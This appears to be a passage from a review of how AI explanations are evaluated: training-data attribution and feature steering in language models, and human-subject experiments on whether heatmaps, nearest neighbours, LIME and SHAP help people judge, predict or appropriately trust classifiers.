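Retraining a large language model for each explanation would take too much compute, so Chang and colleagues measured a passage's influence by adding a training step on it instead of removing it. They searched the full training data and also ran a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where they knew which sentences stated each fact.

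One training step on a sentence that stated the fact raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.52 percentage points. Sentences chosen by text matching raised it by 0.41 points. Sentences chosen by TrackStar, a gradient method, raised it by 0.90 points, although fewer than half of its top-ten lists included a sentence stating the fact. A search engine that always found such a sentence would therefore score lower than TrackStar on this measure of influence.

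Results depend heavily on the size of the search. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had seemed to work well in tests where it picked the right sentences from among about 300 wrong ones. Chang and colleagues scored it by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the top result states the fact, 1/2 if only the second does, and so on. Their version of TRAK scored 0.401 in the small test. When it searched all 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001, and the sentences it picked slightly lowered the probability of the right answer.

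The share of TrackStar's passages that stated the fact rose as facts became more common in the training data, but fell for facts with more than 10,000 mentions. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such facts early, so by the end of training another mention hardly changes the model. If so, TrackStar will underrate the passages from which the model first learned those facts.

They also searched for the sources of 1,592 wrong answers. In 28.5% of cases, they found a passage that stated the model's answer, and many of these answers were right in another sense. For example, the model answered that Ricky Gervais worked as an actor when the expected answer was comedian. More often, the passages matched only part of the question, such as a name, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations. A developer could use this difference to distinguish gaps in an answer key from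 real errors.

Madsen and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, so they retrieve similar training text instead. They argue that similarity is meaningful if it reflects the model's own representation, which is guaranteed when the search uses the same encoder as the prediction. But their index stores about 11 billion passages as vectors from a different model, and a small trained network maps Steerling's representation into that model's vector space, so the guarantee doesn't cover their system. When they tested the index, the search returned the right passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time, but this measures only how well the search works, not whether Steerling treats the passages as similar.

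### Changing features inside a model

Researchers can also remove or strengthen something inside the network, which avoids unnatural text. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this with GPT-2 Small in October 2026. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites GPT-2's internal numbers at one layer as 32,768 features, most of which are zero for any given sentence. They then trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and computed attribution scores for both.

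To test the scores, they strengthened 116 features one at a time and measured how far GPT-2's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" moved. For the small neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects:

| Average attribution score | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
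|---|---|---|
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural network | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, neural network | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| All three methods, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence of faithfulness. Methods can agree just because they share assumptions, and these three are mathematically identical for the linear classifier.

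The results on direction are weaker evidence against the methods than they look. For the linear classifier, the average score of a feature is its weight times the difference between its average value in the 2,000 test sentences and its average value in 100 reference sentences. Both groups are random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the true difference is zero, and the sign of the score depends mostly on which sentences ended up in each group. Even a perfect explanation of the classifier would fail this test. The weights don't have this problem, and they predicted the direction best.

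Scores for single sentences, which avoid the averaging, predicted the direction of the effect better than the averages did, but the correlation was still only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.10 for the neural network. For this comparison, the researchers switched features off instead of strengthening them.

The scores explain the classifiers, but the test measures effects in GPT-2 itself. If a classifier relies on a feature that GPT-2 represents but doesn't use, an attribution method that scores the feature highly is faithful to the classifier but does badly on the test. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people use such scores to draw conclusions about the language model. The test evaluates the classifier and the explanation together, so a poor result doesn't show which one failed.

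### Training a model to cope with removal

Madsen and colleagues argued in August 2026 that these problems have a common cause. Ordinary training rewards good predictions on complete inputs but does not train a model to respond sensibly when part of the input is missing. A deletion test therefore partly measures how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs. They propose two conditions for a faithful attribution. Its scores must predict the effect of an input change to within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on that kind of change.

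Steerling-8B meets the second condition for missing words because its training hides random tokens behind a mask and has the model fill them in. Masked text is therefore a normal input for the model, and the mask comes to mean "no information here". Steerling learns to handle removal in its ordinary training, whereas ROAR trains a new network for the test, so with Steerling testers can examine the same model that people use. Earlier work did something similar by fine-tuning existing models on masked text, which takes less training when a developer already has a model.

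Steerling scores the words of a prompt using Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Madsen and colleagues say the model was trained on the path from the mask to the word, but training covers only the two ends of that path, not the blends of mask and word in between. Masking a word and measuring the change in the output would avoid these blends.

Steerling also has a layer that splits its output into contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. The model's final step only adds these contributions up, so the split is exact. Steerling's developer, Guide Labs, reports that this layer takes up 4% of the model's parameters, and that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

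Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact split can still mislead a reader. A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. Its score would correctly predict what happens when someone turns the concept down, but a reader who saw only the label would have no reason to suspect that gender had affected the output.

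## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge and predict a model

A deletion test can show that a heatmap marks pixels the classifier depends on. It can't show whether a person who sees the heatmap will make better decisions. To find out, researchers give people a model's outputs, with or without explanations, and score their answers. They mostly use three tasks:

- accept or reject a single prediction
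- pick the right prediction from several, each with its own explanation
- predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is right

Only the prediction task directly tests whether people understand the model. When judging whether a label is correct, someone who knows birds can often reject a wrong species name without learning anything from the heatmap. Scores also need to be compared with a baseline, because if a classifier labels about 70% of the test photographs correctly, a person who always accepts its label scores about 70% without looking at the explanations.

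### Accepting or rejecting one prediction

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. It tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers that produce an explanation as part of classifying. BagNet adds up evidence from small regions of a photograph. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare regions of the photograph with prototypes, which are patches of training photographs that the network has learned to treat as typical. Most of the studies used photographs of birds, because few people can tell 200 species apart, and hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

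In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. The last column of this table applies Bayes' rule for someone who starts out 50% sure that the prediction is right:

| Method, on birds | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Chance that a believed prediction is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 52% |
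| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 57% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 58% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 51% |

For Grad-CAM, the probability that a prediction is right when a person finds its explanation convincing is 0.724 ÷ (0.724 + 0.672), or about 52%. When they find it unconvincing, the probability is 46%. A person therefore learns very little about whether the prediction is right from how convincing they find the explanation.

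Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias. They may be right, but every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from a general habit of agreeing with computers. The small gap between the two rates is a firmer result, but it doesn't show that the Grad-CAM maps were unfaithful. A classifier can use a bird's wing to identify the species and still get it wrong, and a faithful map would then highlight the wing and look sensible.

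In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users to accept or reject labels from one ImageNet classifier, either for ImageNet photographs in general or for dog breeds. Every user saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. One group saw no explanation, and each of the other users saw one of four kinds. Two were heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the label its highest score. The third was a heatmap from a separate network that marks the most noticeable object in any photograph, without using the classifier. The fourth was the three nearest training photographs from the predicted class.

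| Explanation | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Noticeable-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, users shown nearest neighbours did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, users shown either nearest neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than those shown no explanation. The classifier had mislabelled two thirds of the dog test photographs, so a user who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs.

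Users were about as accurate with the noticeable-object map as with Grad-CAM on both sets. Since the noticeable-object map contains no information about the classifier, users' accuracy in this task can't be evidence that a heatmap is faithful. But neither map clearly improved accuracy over no explanation, so users may have paid little attention to either.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that neighbours worked better on everyday images because users could more easily see when the neighbours didn't match the image being classified. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", but the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. When the classifier mislabelled a dog, the nearest photographs often showed a breed that a lay person couldn't distinguish from the right one.

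The results also depend on which photographs people see. Half of the mislabelled images were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also calculated accuracy for the unaltered photographs alone, weighted by how often each kind occurs in the full collection. On dog breeds, people shown nearest neighbours were then the most accurate, at 82.88%. No other group matched the 81.14% achieved by a simple automatic rule that accepted every label above a set confidence. Heatmaps did help on the unaltered ImageNet photographs, which show familiar things. People given only the confidence score reached 84.79%, and adding a heatmap raised this to as much as 88.77%, compared with 80.79% for the same kind of automatic rule.

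In a test with 11 machine-learning researchers, the six who used neighbours averaged 76.67% and the five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%. The difference is in the same direction as in the ImageNet results, but with so few people, one or two unusual participants could account for much of it.

Automatic scores were a poor guide to which heatmaps would help. For photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, the team compared users' accuracy with three common scores, which all measure how well a heatmap matches a box that a person has drawn around the object. The correlations were 0.15 to 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between such scores and participants' confidence in a prediction. These scores measure plausibility, so the results don't show whether heatmaps that do better on a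 deletion test would help people more.

More recent experiments have moved to new settings rather than replicating earlier studies. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that in visual reasoning, most of the gain in people's accuracy came from seeing the AI's prediction. There was no significant difference among the effects of adding highlighted input features, written explanations or probabilities. In logical reasoning with text, people performed best with explanations written by a language model. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that experts using a model that names the concepts behind its prediction were right 75% of the time. They were right 81.7% of the time when they also had saliency maps, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the difference (p = 0.09).

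### When neighbours hide a mistake

A larger study found that nearest neighbours can make people worse at catching errors. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, recruited about 60 users for each type of explanation on each of two sets of photographs, ImageNet and birds. Half of the labels were wrong.

One of their classifiers labels a photograph by a vote among the 20 training photographs nearest to it in a hidden layer, then shows the user up to five that carry the winning label. Another, CHM-Corr, re-ranks the nearest photographs by comparing small patches, such as one bird's head with another's, and draws boxes around the five pairs of patches that matched best. A third group of users saw an ordinary classifier's label with no explanation. These are the results for birds:

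| Explanation | Correct labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.87% | 58.78% | 65.50% |
| Nearest neighbours | 96.3% | 66.78% | 64.75% |
| Neighbours with matched patches | 85.99% | 46.55% | 69.72% |

Users shown plain neighbours accepted 81.53% of all labels, correct or not. Neighbours made them more willing to accept both correct and wrong labels, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In 21 cases, a user shown neighbours accepted the label "Western gull" for a California gull.

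The votes of these neighbours had decided the label, so they were not a post-hoc guess at the classifier's reasons. People still caught fewer mistakes with them than without them. The explanation was true but selective, because it left out any of the 20 photographs that had voted for another species. Users could tell from the confidence score how many had done so, but couldn't see what those photographs looked like.

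As with the Caspian terns described earlier, neighbours from the predicted class nearly always seem to support the label, because the classifier picks a species whose photographs resemble the input and the program then picks the photographs of that species most similar to the input.

CHM-Corr's benefit seems to have come from the boxes. When Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen showed another group the same re-ranked neighbours without the boxes, overall accuracy was 65.72%, about the same as with no explanation. They suggest that users became suspicious when a box fell on the background or another uninformative patch. If so, the boxes helped by revealing poor reasons for a label, which users can't see in a plain photograph.

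On ImageNet, users with no explanation did best, at 81.56%, and users with plain neighbours did worst, at 75.76%. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, neighbours helped on ImageNet. The 2021 groups all judged the same classifier, while each classifier in the 2022 study had its own photographs and mistakes. Some of the difference between the 2022 groups may therefore come from how easy those mistakes were to spot.

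PCNN, the method described earlier, also shows neighbours from other likely classes. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 60 lay users. Of these, 33 saw five neighbours from the predicted species and 27 saw one from each of the five most probable species:

| | Predicted species only | Five species |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Correct labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |

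Seeing other species more than doubled the share of mistakes that people caught. It also made them doubt correct labels more often. The overall figure rose because the researchers drew equal numbers of correct and wrong labels, whereas the system is right about 88.59% of the full set of bird photographs. If people behaved the same way on that set, their accuracy would be

predicted species only: 0.886 × 90.99% + 0.114 × 22.28% ≈ 83%

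five species: 0.886 × 79.78% + 0.114 × 49.31% ≈ 76%

Accepting every label would beat both. On these figures, neighbours from five species raise accuracy only where the system is wrong more than about 29% of the time. They could still be useful on the full set if missing a mistake is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct label, as it might be in medicine. The calculation is only a rough guide, because people who knew mistakes were rare might behave differently.

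Showing people alternative answers may not be enough to help them correct a model's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model's answer was right, but when it was wrong, the increase was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant. These tasks differed from bird identification, and people were not given a photograph to check each alternative against, as they are with PCNN.

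### Picking the right prediction among several

If a person sees one convincing explanation, they have nothing to weigh it against. Kim and colleagues therefore showed participants four candidate classes for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and asked which was correct. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also asked which class the model had predicted. Guessing gives 25% on either question. For birds, participants answered correctly this often:

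| Method | Which class is correct? | Which class did the model predict? |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, model right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
| Grad-CAM, model wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| BagNet, model right | 45.6% | 50.4% |
| BagNet, model wrong | 32.0% | 30.0% |

When the classifier was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM maps identified its prediction about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they identified the correct species no more often than by guessing. The maps therefore gave them some information about what the classifier had predicted but almost none about whether it was wrong. This is reasonable for a faithful explanation, which should favour the label the model chose, but it does little to help users catch errors.

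The BagNet results show a different problem, which is that people can struggle to read an explanation even when it is completely faithful to the model. BagNet gives each class a heatmap, adds up the values in each and predicts the class with the highest total, so the heatmaps describe its decision exactly. Participants could identify the prediction by finding the most strongly coloured map, but they managed this half the time when the model was right and hardly more often than chance when it was wrong, because the maps for the leading classes looked alike.

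On ImageNet, participants with Grad-CAM maps found the correct class only 51.2% of the time when the model was right, and 30.0% when it was wrong. Telling participants the name of the correct class lowered the first figure slightly, to 49.2%. Kim and colleagues suggest that the name may have led participants to prefer the map that best covered the named object, which might not be the map for the correct class.

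For the prototype networks, the team used only photographs that the model had classified correctly. Participants identified the right species 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. They also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching region of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52 in two studies, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Both networks classify by these scores, so the explanation is accurate when it shows two patches as a match, but people evidently judge similarity by other features.

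Participants still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving.

### Predicting what the model will do

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label a photograph as related to baseball. Everyone did three blocks of 20 photographs and learned the classifier's answer after each one. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the four photographs nearest to the target, whatever their class.

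By the last block, people with neighbours predicted 14.3 of the 20 answers correctly and people without them predicted 12.8. The difference is highly significant. However, the classifier was right about 14 of the 20 photographs in each block, so a person who labelled the photographs themselves and assumed that the classifier would agree could have scored about 14. Neighbours mostly brought people up to that level, while people without them lost points by predicting mistakes on photographs that the classifier got right.

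Neighbours helped when most of them belonged to the class the classifier chose, and they hurt when most did not. The search method may have caused some of the cases where most did not, because the program reduced the classifier's 4,096 numbers for each photograph to two coordinates before measuring distances. Glasgow and colleagues had also chosen photographs whose neighbours often came from the other class.

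The neighbours also made people's own judgements of the photographs less accurate. Participants said whether they themselves thought each photograph was about baseball. In the group with neighbours, accuracy on this easy question fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while the other group stayed at about 98%. For one photograph, only 56% of those with neighbours answered correctly, compared with 99% of those without. An explanation can change how people interpret the input as well as what they believe about the model.

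Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a stricter test of prediction with two versions. In forward simulation, people predict a model's output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

Their forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
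2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

Participants saw no explanations for the new inputs. A LIME explanation includes the model's prediction, so anyone who saw one could have read off the answer. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, which meant that someone who always gave the true label would score 50%.

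One study tested how well 32 undergraduates could predict a model's outputs on film reviews and income records, using five kinds of explanation. Two results were statistically significant. On income records, LIME raised accuracy by 11.25 percentage points from an average of about 71%. In counterfactual tests, a prototype model that showed the most similar known case raised accuracy by 9.53 points from about 63%. The other changes ranged from a fall of 2.64 points to a rise of 7.36, and combining all the methods brought no clear gain.

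Both successes are somewhat uncertain. The paper reports 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance at the usual threshold. Practice could also have raised the second score, and the experiment had no group that took the test twice without explanations to measure this effect. However, scores changed little for most methods, which suggests that practice mattered little. The margins of error were often around 10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

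In one of their examples, an explanation that looked accurate failed in this task. The model rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and LIME gave every word it listed a tiny weight. The researchers then replaced three of those words, and the prediction became negative. LIME's weights gave no indication that these changes would matter, and after seeing explanations, participants predicted the reversal in only 7 of 13 responses.

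Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Their ratings didn't predict whether they then answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A developer who asks users whether they like an explanation learns little about whether it will help them predict the model. Researchers have since applied the counterfactual test to language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare attribution scores put into words with reasons the language model writes itself.

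### Information that people don't extract

When an explanation doesn't help, either it lacks the information people need or people fail to use it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, separated these possibilities by training a program to do the task with the same information people would get. If the program succeeds, that information was sufficient.

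In the first comparison, which used LIME explanations, the programs predicted the model's outputs with 94% to 100% accuracy, while the people in Hase and Bansal's experiment reached 81.9%. The comparison is unfair because the programs saw explanations of the same inputs they were tested on.

A better comparison comes from a task that both did under similar conditions. Given an input, the model's output and an explanation, they had to say whether the output would rise if a particular feature increased. The programs learned from 16 examples and people from 15, with 20 people for each type of explanation:

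| Explanation | Program | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| Generalised additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 48.6% |

A generalised additive model adds up a separate curve for each feature. LIME scores evidently contained nearly all the information needed, but people extracted only part of it. Chen and colleagues report that many but not all participants worked out how to use the scores. SHAP scores helped the program no more than having no explanation. Even with 1,000 examples, it reached only 64.9%, compared with 60.3% without an explanation. This fits the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which covers questions of this kind.

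The order was reversed in another task, where participants had to detect whether someone had damaged the training data by replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age. With 1,000 records and their explanations in each question, the program was right 100% of the time with SHAP and 75.9% with LIME. People scored 67.4% with SHAP, 48.0% with LIME and 40.7% with the model's predictions alone. With a single record per question, the program was right only 63.2% of the time even with SHAP, because one local explanation reveals little about a fault in the whole dataset.

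None of these experiments shows directly whether a more faithful explanation improves people's understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, point out that earlier studies either used explanations that were plainly right or plainly wrong, or compared methods whose heatmaps also differed in appearance and complexity. To vary correctness alone, they simulated an AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes according to a known part of each line, and highlighted a region that overlapped with this part by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The lines had no meaning, so participants couldn't rely on expectations about the subject. Other experiments measure or vary those expectations directly.

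The 200 participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Those who saw 70% or 55% correct explanations did worse than those who saw fully correct ones, but the 55% group did no worse than the 70% group. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Developers who raise a faithfulness score by a few points may therefore not help users.

In Baer and colleagues' experiment, only some participants predicted the AI's answers well above chance, even with fully correct explanations. Less correct explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. A few people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

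## Experiments on how prior expectations shape the reading of an explanation

HIVE didn't record what participants expected beforehand, so it couldn't show whether they believed wrong predictions out of confirmation bias or out of general trust in computers.

Suppose two people see a heatmap that marks the feeder in a photograph of a hummingbird. One expected the classifier to rely on the bird, and the other already suspected that it relied on the feeder. Both should find the map equally convincing if people simply trust the machine, but the second person should find it more convincing if people are prone to confirmation bias.

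To test how prior beliefs affect the way people read an explanation, researchers have to record those beliefs beforehand or assign them at random. They also need explanations that agree with some of the beliefs and conflict with others, and a group that sees predictions without explanations, because a prediction can change beliefs too.

Few experiments meet this standard. In their paper on semantic match, Cinà and colleagues called the evidence on confirmation bias in AI explanations scarce and cited two papers that had found such bias. Wan and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment in which people assessed risks with the help of a predictive model. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) includes a study of property experts that comes close to meeting the standard.

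### Beliefs that move further when the explanation agrees

Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 experts through a German real-estate association and asked them to price flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The flats differed only in their city, in whether they had a balcony, and in the share of Green voters in the district. The main part of the study had three steps:

1. For four flats, the experts used sliders to state how many euros per square metre each characteristic added to the price or took off it. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.
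2. They priced eight more flats. One group had no help, another saw an AI system's predictions, and a third saw the predictions along with a SHAP score in euros for each characteristic.
3. They went back to the first four flats and set the sliders again, without help.

The experts' beliefs changed by an average of €166 with no help, €165 with predictions alone and €299 with SHAP scores. So the experts learned from the explanations, but apparently not from the predictions.

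To see how strongly the scores pulled on each belief, the researchers treated the later belief as a mixture:

later belief = a × earlier belief + (1 − a) × SHAP score

They then estimated the weights by regression, allowing the weight on the SHAP score to depend on whether the score agreed with the earlier belief. They counted a score as agreeing if it had the same sign as the belief, which happened in about half of all cases. Adding up their coefficients gives these weights on the SHAP score:

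| Earlier beliefs | Score conflicts | Score agrees |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low confidence (1 to 3) | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High confidence (4 or 5) | 0.15 | 0.45 |

For a confident expert, a SHAP score of €600 contributed about €270 to the later belief if it agreed with the expert's earlier belief, but only about €90 if it conflicted. Confidence made almost no difference to how much experts took from scores that agreed with them, so the bias, if it is one, was in giving less weight to scores that conflicted.

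The gap between agreeing and conflicting scores was statistically significant for high-confidence beliefs but not for low-confidence ones. Only 59 experts saw SHAP scores, and they supplied just 222 high-confidence beliefs. The difference between the two gaps is about 1.6 times its standard error, so the evidence that confidence matters is only suggestive.

Bauer and colleagues argue that someone who followed Bayes' rule would give agreeing and conflicting explanations the same weight, but this is true only if the person already knows how reliable the explanations are. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that balconies raise prices, and thinks the SHAP scores are equally likely to be informative, with the right sign 95% of the time, or noise, with the right sign only half the time. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the scores are informative rises from 50% to 63% after a score that agrees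 with the expert, and falls to 22% after one that conflicts. For an expert who is only 60% sure about balconies, the two figures are 54% and 45%. A rational expert could therefore discount conflicting explanations, and do so more when confident. The experiment shows that prior beliefs affect how people use an explanation, but not that the experts were making a mistake.

The study has two further limits. First, the researchers didn't randomly assign which experts saw scores that conflicted with their beliefs. That depended on what the experts already believed, and those with unusual beliefs may be more stubborn in general. Second, the sliders measured beliefs about prices, not about the model. An expert could correctly read a SHAP score as showing that the model lowers its price estimate for a balcony, and still think the model is wrong about balconies.

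Experts who had seen explanations also applied what they had learned to a market the explanations didn't cover. The SHAP scores for Frankfurt and Cologne had linked Green voters to higher prices. At the end of the experiment, each expert priced a flat in Chemnitz, a smaller city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. In a district with few Green voters, the average estimate was €3,140 per square metre among experts who had seen SHAP scores and €5,141 among those who had seen only predictions. In a district with many, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600 respectively. Seeing the scores made the Chemnitz estimates no more or less accurate overall.

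Bauer and colleagues found a similar asymmetry among 607 lay people who played an investment game. Players saw ten traits of a borrower and decided whether to invest money that the borrower might keep. They did this on their own for ten borrowers, with an AI system's predictions for 20 more, and then again for the first ten. One group saw LIME scores with the predictions.

At first, players relied most on how agreeable the borrower was, a trait LIME gave almost no weight. Players who saw the scores relied on it 45% less while the scores were visible, but relied on it as before once the scores were gone. They already tended to distrust competitive borrowers and trust patient ones, and LIME's scores were consistent with both views. Their reliance on these two traits rose by 149% and 59%, and these increases lasted. This evidence is weaker than that from the experts' sliders, because the researchers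 had to infer beliefs from investment choices. It also rests on a single trait whose score clearly went against expectations, and a short bar on a chart may simply be easier to forget than a long one.

### Following a model whose reasons look wrong

If people accepted only explanations that matched their expectations, an absurd heatmap would lead them to reject a bad model's advice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, the experiment on biased models mentioned near the start. Each clinician read case notes and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

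The clinicians assessed two patients without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed three patients with an ordinary model's predictions and three with those of a deliberately biased model. A random half or so saw heatmaps as well. According to the University of Michigan, the researchers had trained one of the biased models to predict age and presented its output to clinicians as a prediction of pneumonia. Accuracy changed from the baseline by these amounts, in percentage points:

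| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have slightly reduced accuracy, had no effect, or recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. *The Hospitalist* reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient didn't have.

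Jabbour told the magazine that her team had made the bad heatmaps obvious and had expected clinicians to notice and stop relying on the model. Confirmation bias about the heatmaps can't explain why they kept relying on it, because the heatmaps conflicted with what a clinician would expect. Deference to the model and difficulty understanding the heatmaps are both better explanations. Confirmation bias might still have played a part if the model's prediction matched a diagnosis that a clinician was already considering. To test this, the researchers would have needed each clinician's diagnosis of the same patient before the clinician saw the model's. Accuracy alone also can't show whether clinicians missed the problem or saw it and followed the model anyway.

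Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, collected people's own answers first. Their 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning, either judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again in a new order, thinking aloud, with a model's prediction shown for each. Eight of the predictions came with LIME scores, and each of the other eight came with two nearest neighbours from the training data. The model was right on 62.5% of the questions.

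| Task | Alone | With LIME | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The most informative cases are those where the participant had answered correctly on their own and the model was wrong. Across both tasks, participants kept their correct answer in 24 of 38 such cases with nearest-neighbour explanations, but in only 13 of 31 with LIME.

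The recordings suggest why participants gave up the right answer in the other 18 LIME cases. In eight, they said they had little idea of the answer and deferred to the model. In six, they found the explanation agreeable, sometimes after looking at only some of the features. In the remaining four, they disagreed with the explanation but followed the model anyway. Confirmation bias could account for at most the six cases in which they found the explanation agreeable. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone might have had the same effect.

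Little of the neighbours' success came from revealing the model's reasons. Chen and colleagues chose them by the distance between input features, which ignores the model. But the display showed the model's prediction and the true answer for each neighbour. In 13 of the 24 cases where participants rightly disagreed with the model, the model had been wrong about both neighbours. A user who sees a model fail twice on similar cases has a good reason to doubt it, whatever they expected. Neighbours sometimes also taught participants about the task. One participant rejected the label "teacher" after noticing that the biography, like those of two professors shown beside it, mentioned sophisticated art venues.

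Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory. With 13 people on each task, participants did significantly better with nearest-neighbour explanations than alone on the professions task (p = 0.04), but the improvement on the income task was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

### Too much doubt

Explanations can also make people reject good predictions. In the lending game, players who saw LIME scores made the most profitable decision 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for players who saw only predictions. The harm was concentrated in decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, players with LIME scores overruled it 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for players without them. The LIME scores showed competitiveness counting against the borrower, which matched what players already believed, and players gave this more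 weight than the model's overall prediction. Confirmation bias can therefore lead people to distrust a model as well as to trust it.

A conflicting explanation can have the same effect on a smaller scale. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants abandoned a right answer even though the model agreed with it in 6 of 95 cases with LIME, mostly because they objected to something in the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. This happened in none of the 88 cases with nearest-neighbour explanations.

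Distrust of a model is sometimes justified. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people, few of them experts, a model's loan recommendations. The original model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Participants saw charts from tools such as LIME and SHAP, then answered questions about what the charts showed, whether the model was biased and how much they trusted it. Those who understood the charts better tended to trust the model less (correlation −0.28), because they were more likely to see the bias.

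Three controlled experiments supported this. The effect sizes are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large.

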